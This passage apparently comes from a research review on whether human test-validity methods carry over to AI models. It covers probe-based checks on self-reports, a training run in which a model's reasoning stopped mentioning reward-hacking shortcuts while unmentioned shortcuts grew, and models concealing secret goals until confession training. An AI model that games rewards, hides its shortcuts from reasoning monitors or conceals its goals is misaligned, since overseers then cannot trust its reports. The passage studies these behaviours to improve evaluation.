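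The ratings were only weakly related to the state before the question. Where a rating and its probe were significantly and positively related, the probe explained on average 2.0% of the variance in the ratings when it was read before the question and 13.6% when it was read after. The question shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the previous reply, which mentions no feeling, shifted it just as much.

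The ratings were not specific either. A rating matched its own probe better than the other three in 9 of the 32 combinations of model and state, compared with the 8 expected by chance. A finer comparison found that ratings matched the right probe slightly better than the others. However, the ratings were not arbitrary. When the researchers altered a model's internal activity along a probe's direction, the rating changed as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations.

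These probes are an imperfect standard, partly because Martorell and Bianchi built them from models told to act happy or sad, so the probes may partly measure role-playing. The models were also smaller than today's leading ones, though the results did not improve with size over the range tested. The finding still matters for anyone who gives a model a long questionnaire, because each question may alter the state the next one is supposed to measure.

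### Training as coaching

Cacioli compares training a model to coaching examinees before a test. Coaching changes what the warehouse worker says about his headaches, but not the headaches themselves. Training can change a model's answers, its behaviour, or both, so a researcher who looks only at the answers may conclude that the behaviour has improved when the new answers only conceal it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives a clear example. In a small training run that was not part of any product, Google's scoring put pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts (ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly) became 61% less frequent. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2%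 to 36.4%.

If those signs track shortcuts accurately, there were 126 shortcuts by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned grew from about 11 to 46. Someone who checked only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. In a comparable run without this pressure, the wording stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the change. This is one small run with an indirect measure of shortcuts, but it shows how training against a check can make it unreliable.

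Training can also make a model more forthcoming. Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, wrongly in half of them, and then stated truthfully whether its answer had been correct. They then gave it goals, such as booking flights only with one expensive airline, and told it to keep them secret. Without this training, the model never admitted to a secret goal. After the training it nearly always did, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases. It also revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

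This result gives some support to the idea behind the L scale, that willingness to admit small faults goes with willingness to admit large ones. But the secret goals were in the prompt, and the model confessed to what its instructions contained whether or not it had carried them out. Cooney and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that the method would work as well for goals a model had acquired in training. Li and colleagues also found that the training did not make the model less likely to pursue the secret goal.

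The direction of the distortion is hard to predict. Cacioli compared two pairs of related models, where one model in each pair had extra training to reason before answering. DeepSeek's reasoning model withdrew 94.6% of its correct answers, compared with 8.6% for its counterpart. Qwen's reasoning model kept 97% of its wrong answers, compared with 78% for its counterpart. Researchers therefore need to recheck a model after any further training. They also need some checks that developers never use in training, for the same reason that psychologists keep test items secret.

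### Which designs transfer

| Design | Verdict | Reason or necessary change |
|---|---|---|
| Scores below chance | Transfers | The arithmetic is the same for any test taker. Researchers should balance the position of the correct option and check that the model understood the task. |
| Report against behaviour | Transfers | Researchers can question a model and observe it from the same starting point, but the model must not recognise the test. |
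| Paired items | Transfers with changes | The questions need settled answers and separate conversations. A consistent lie still passes. |
| Uncommon virtue | Transfers with changes | The items must concern faults that researchers can verify and the model can recognise. |
| Rare answers | Does not transfer | No reference group of models known to be honest exists. |
| Easy tasks with cut scores from patients | Does not transfer | Models fail different tasks from people. Researchers can compare a model with itself under different conditions instead. |
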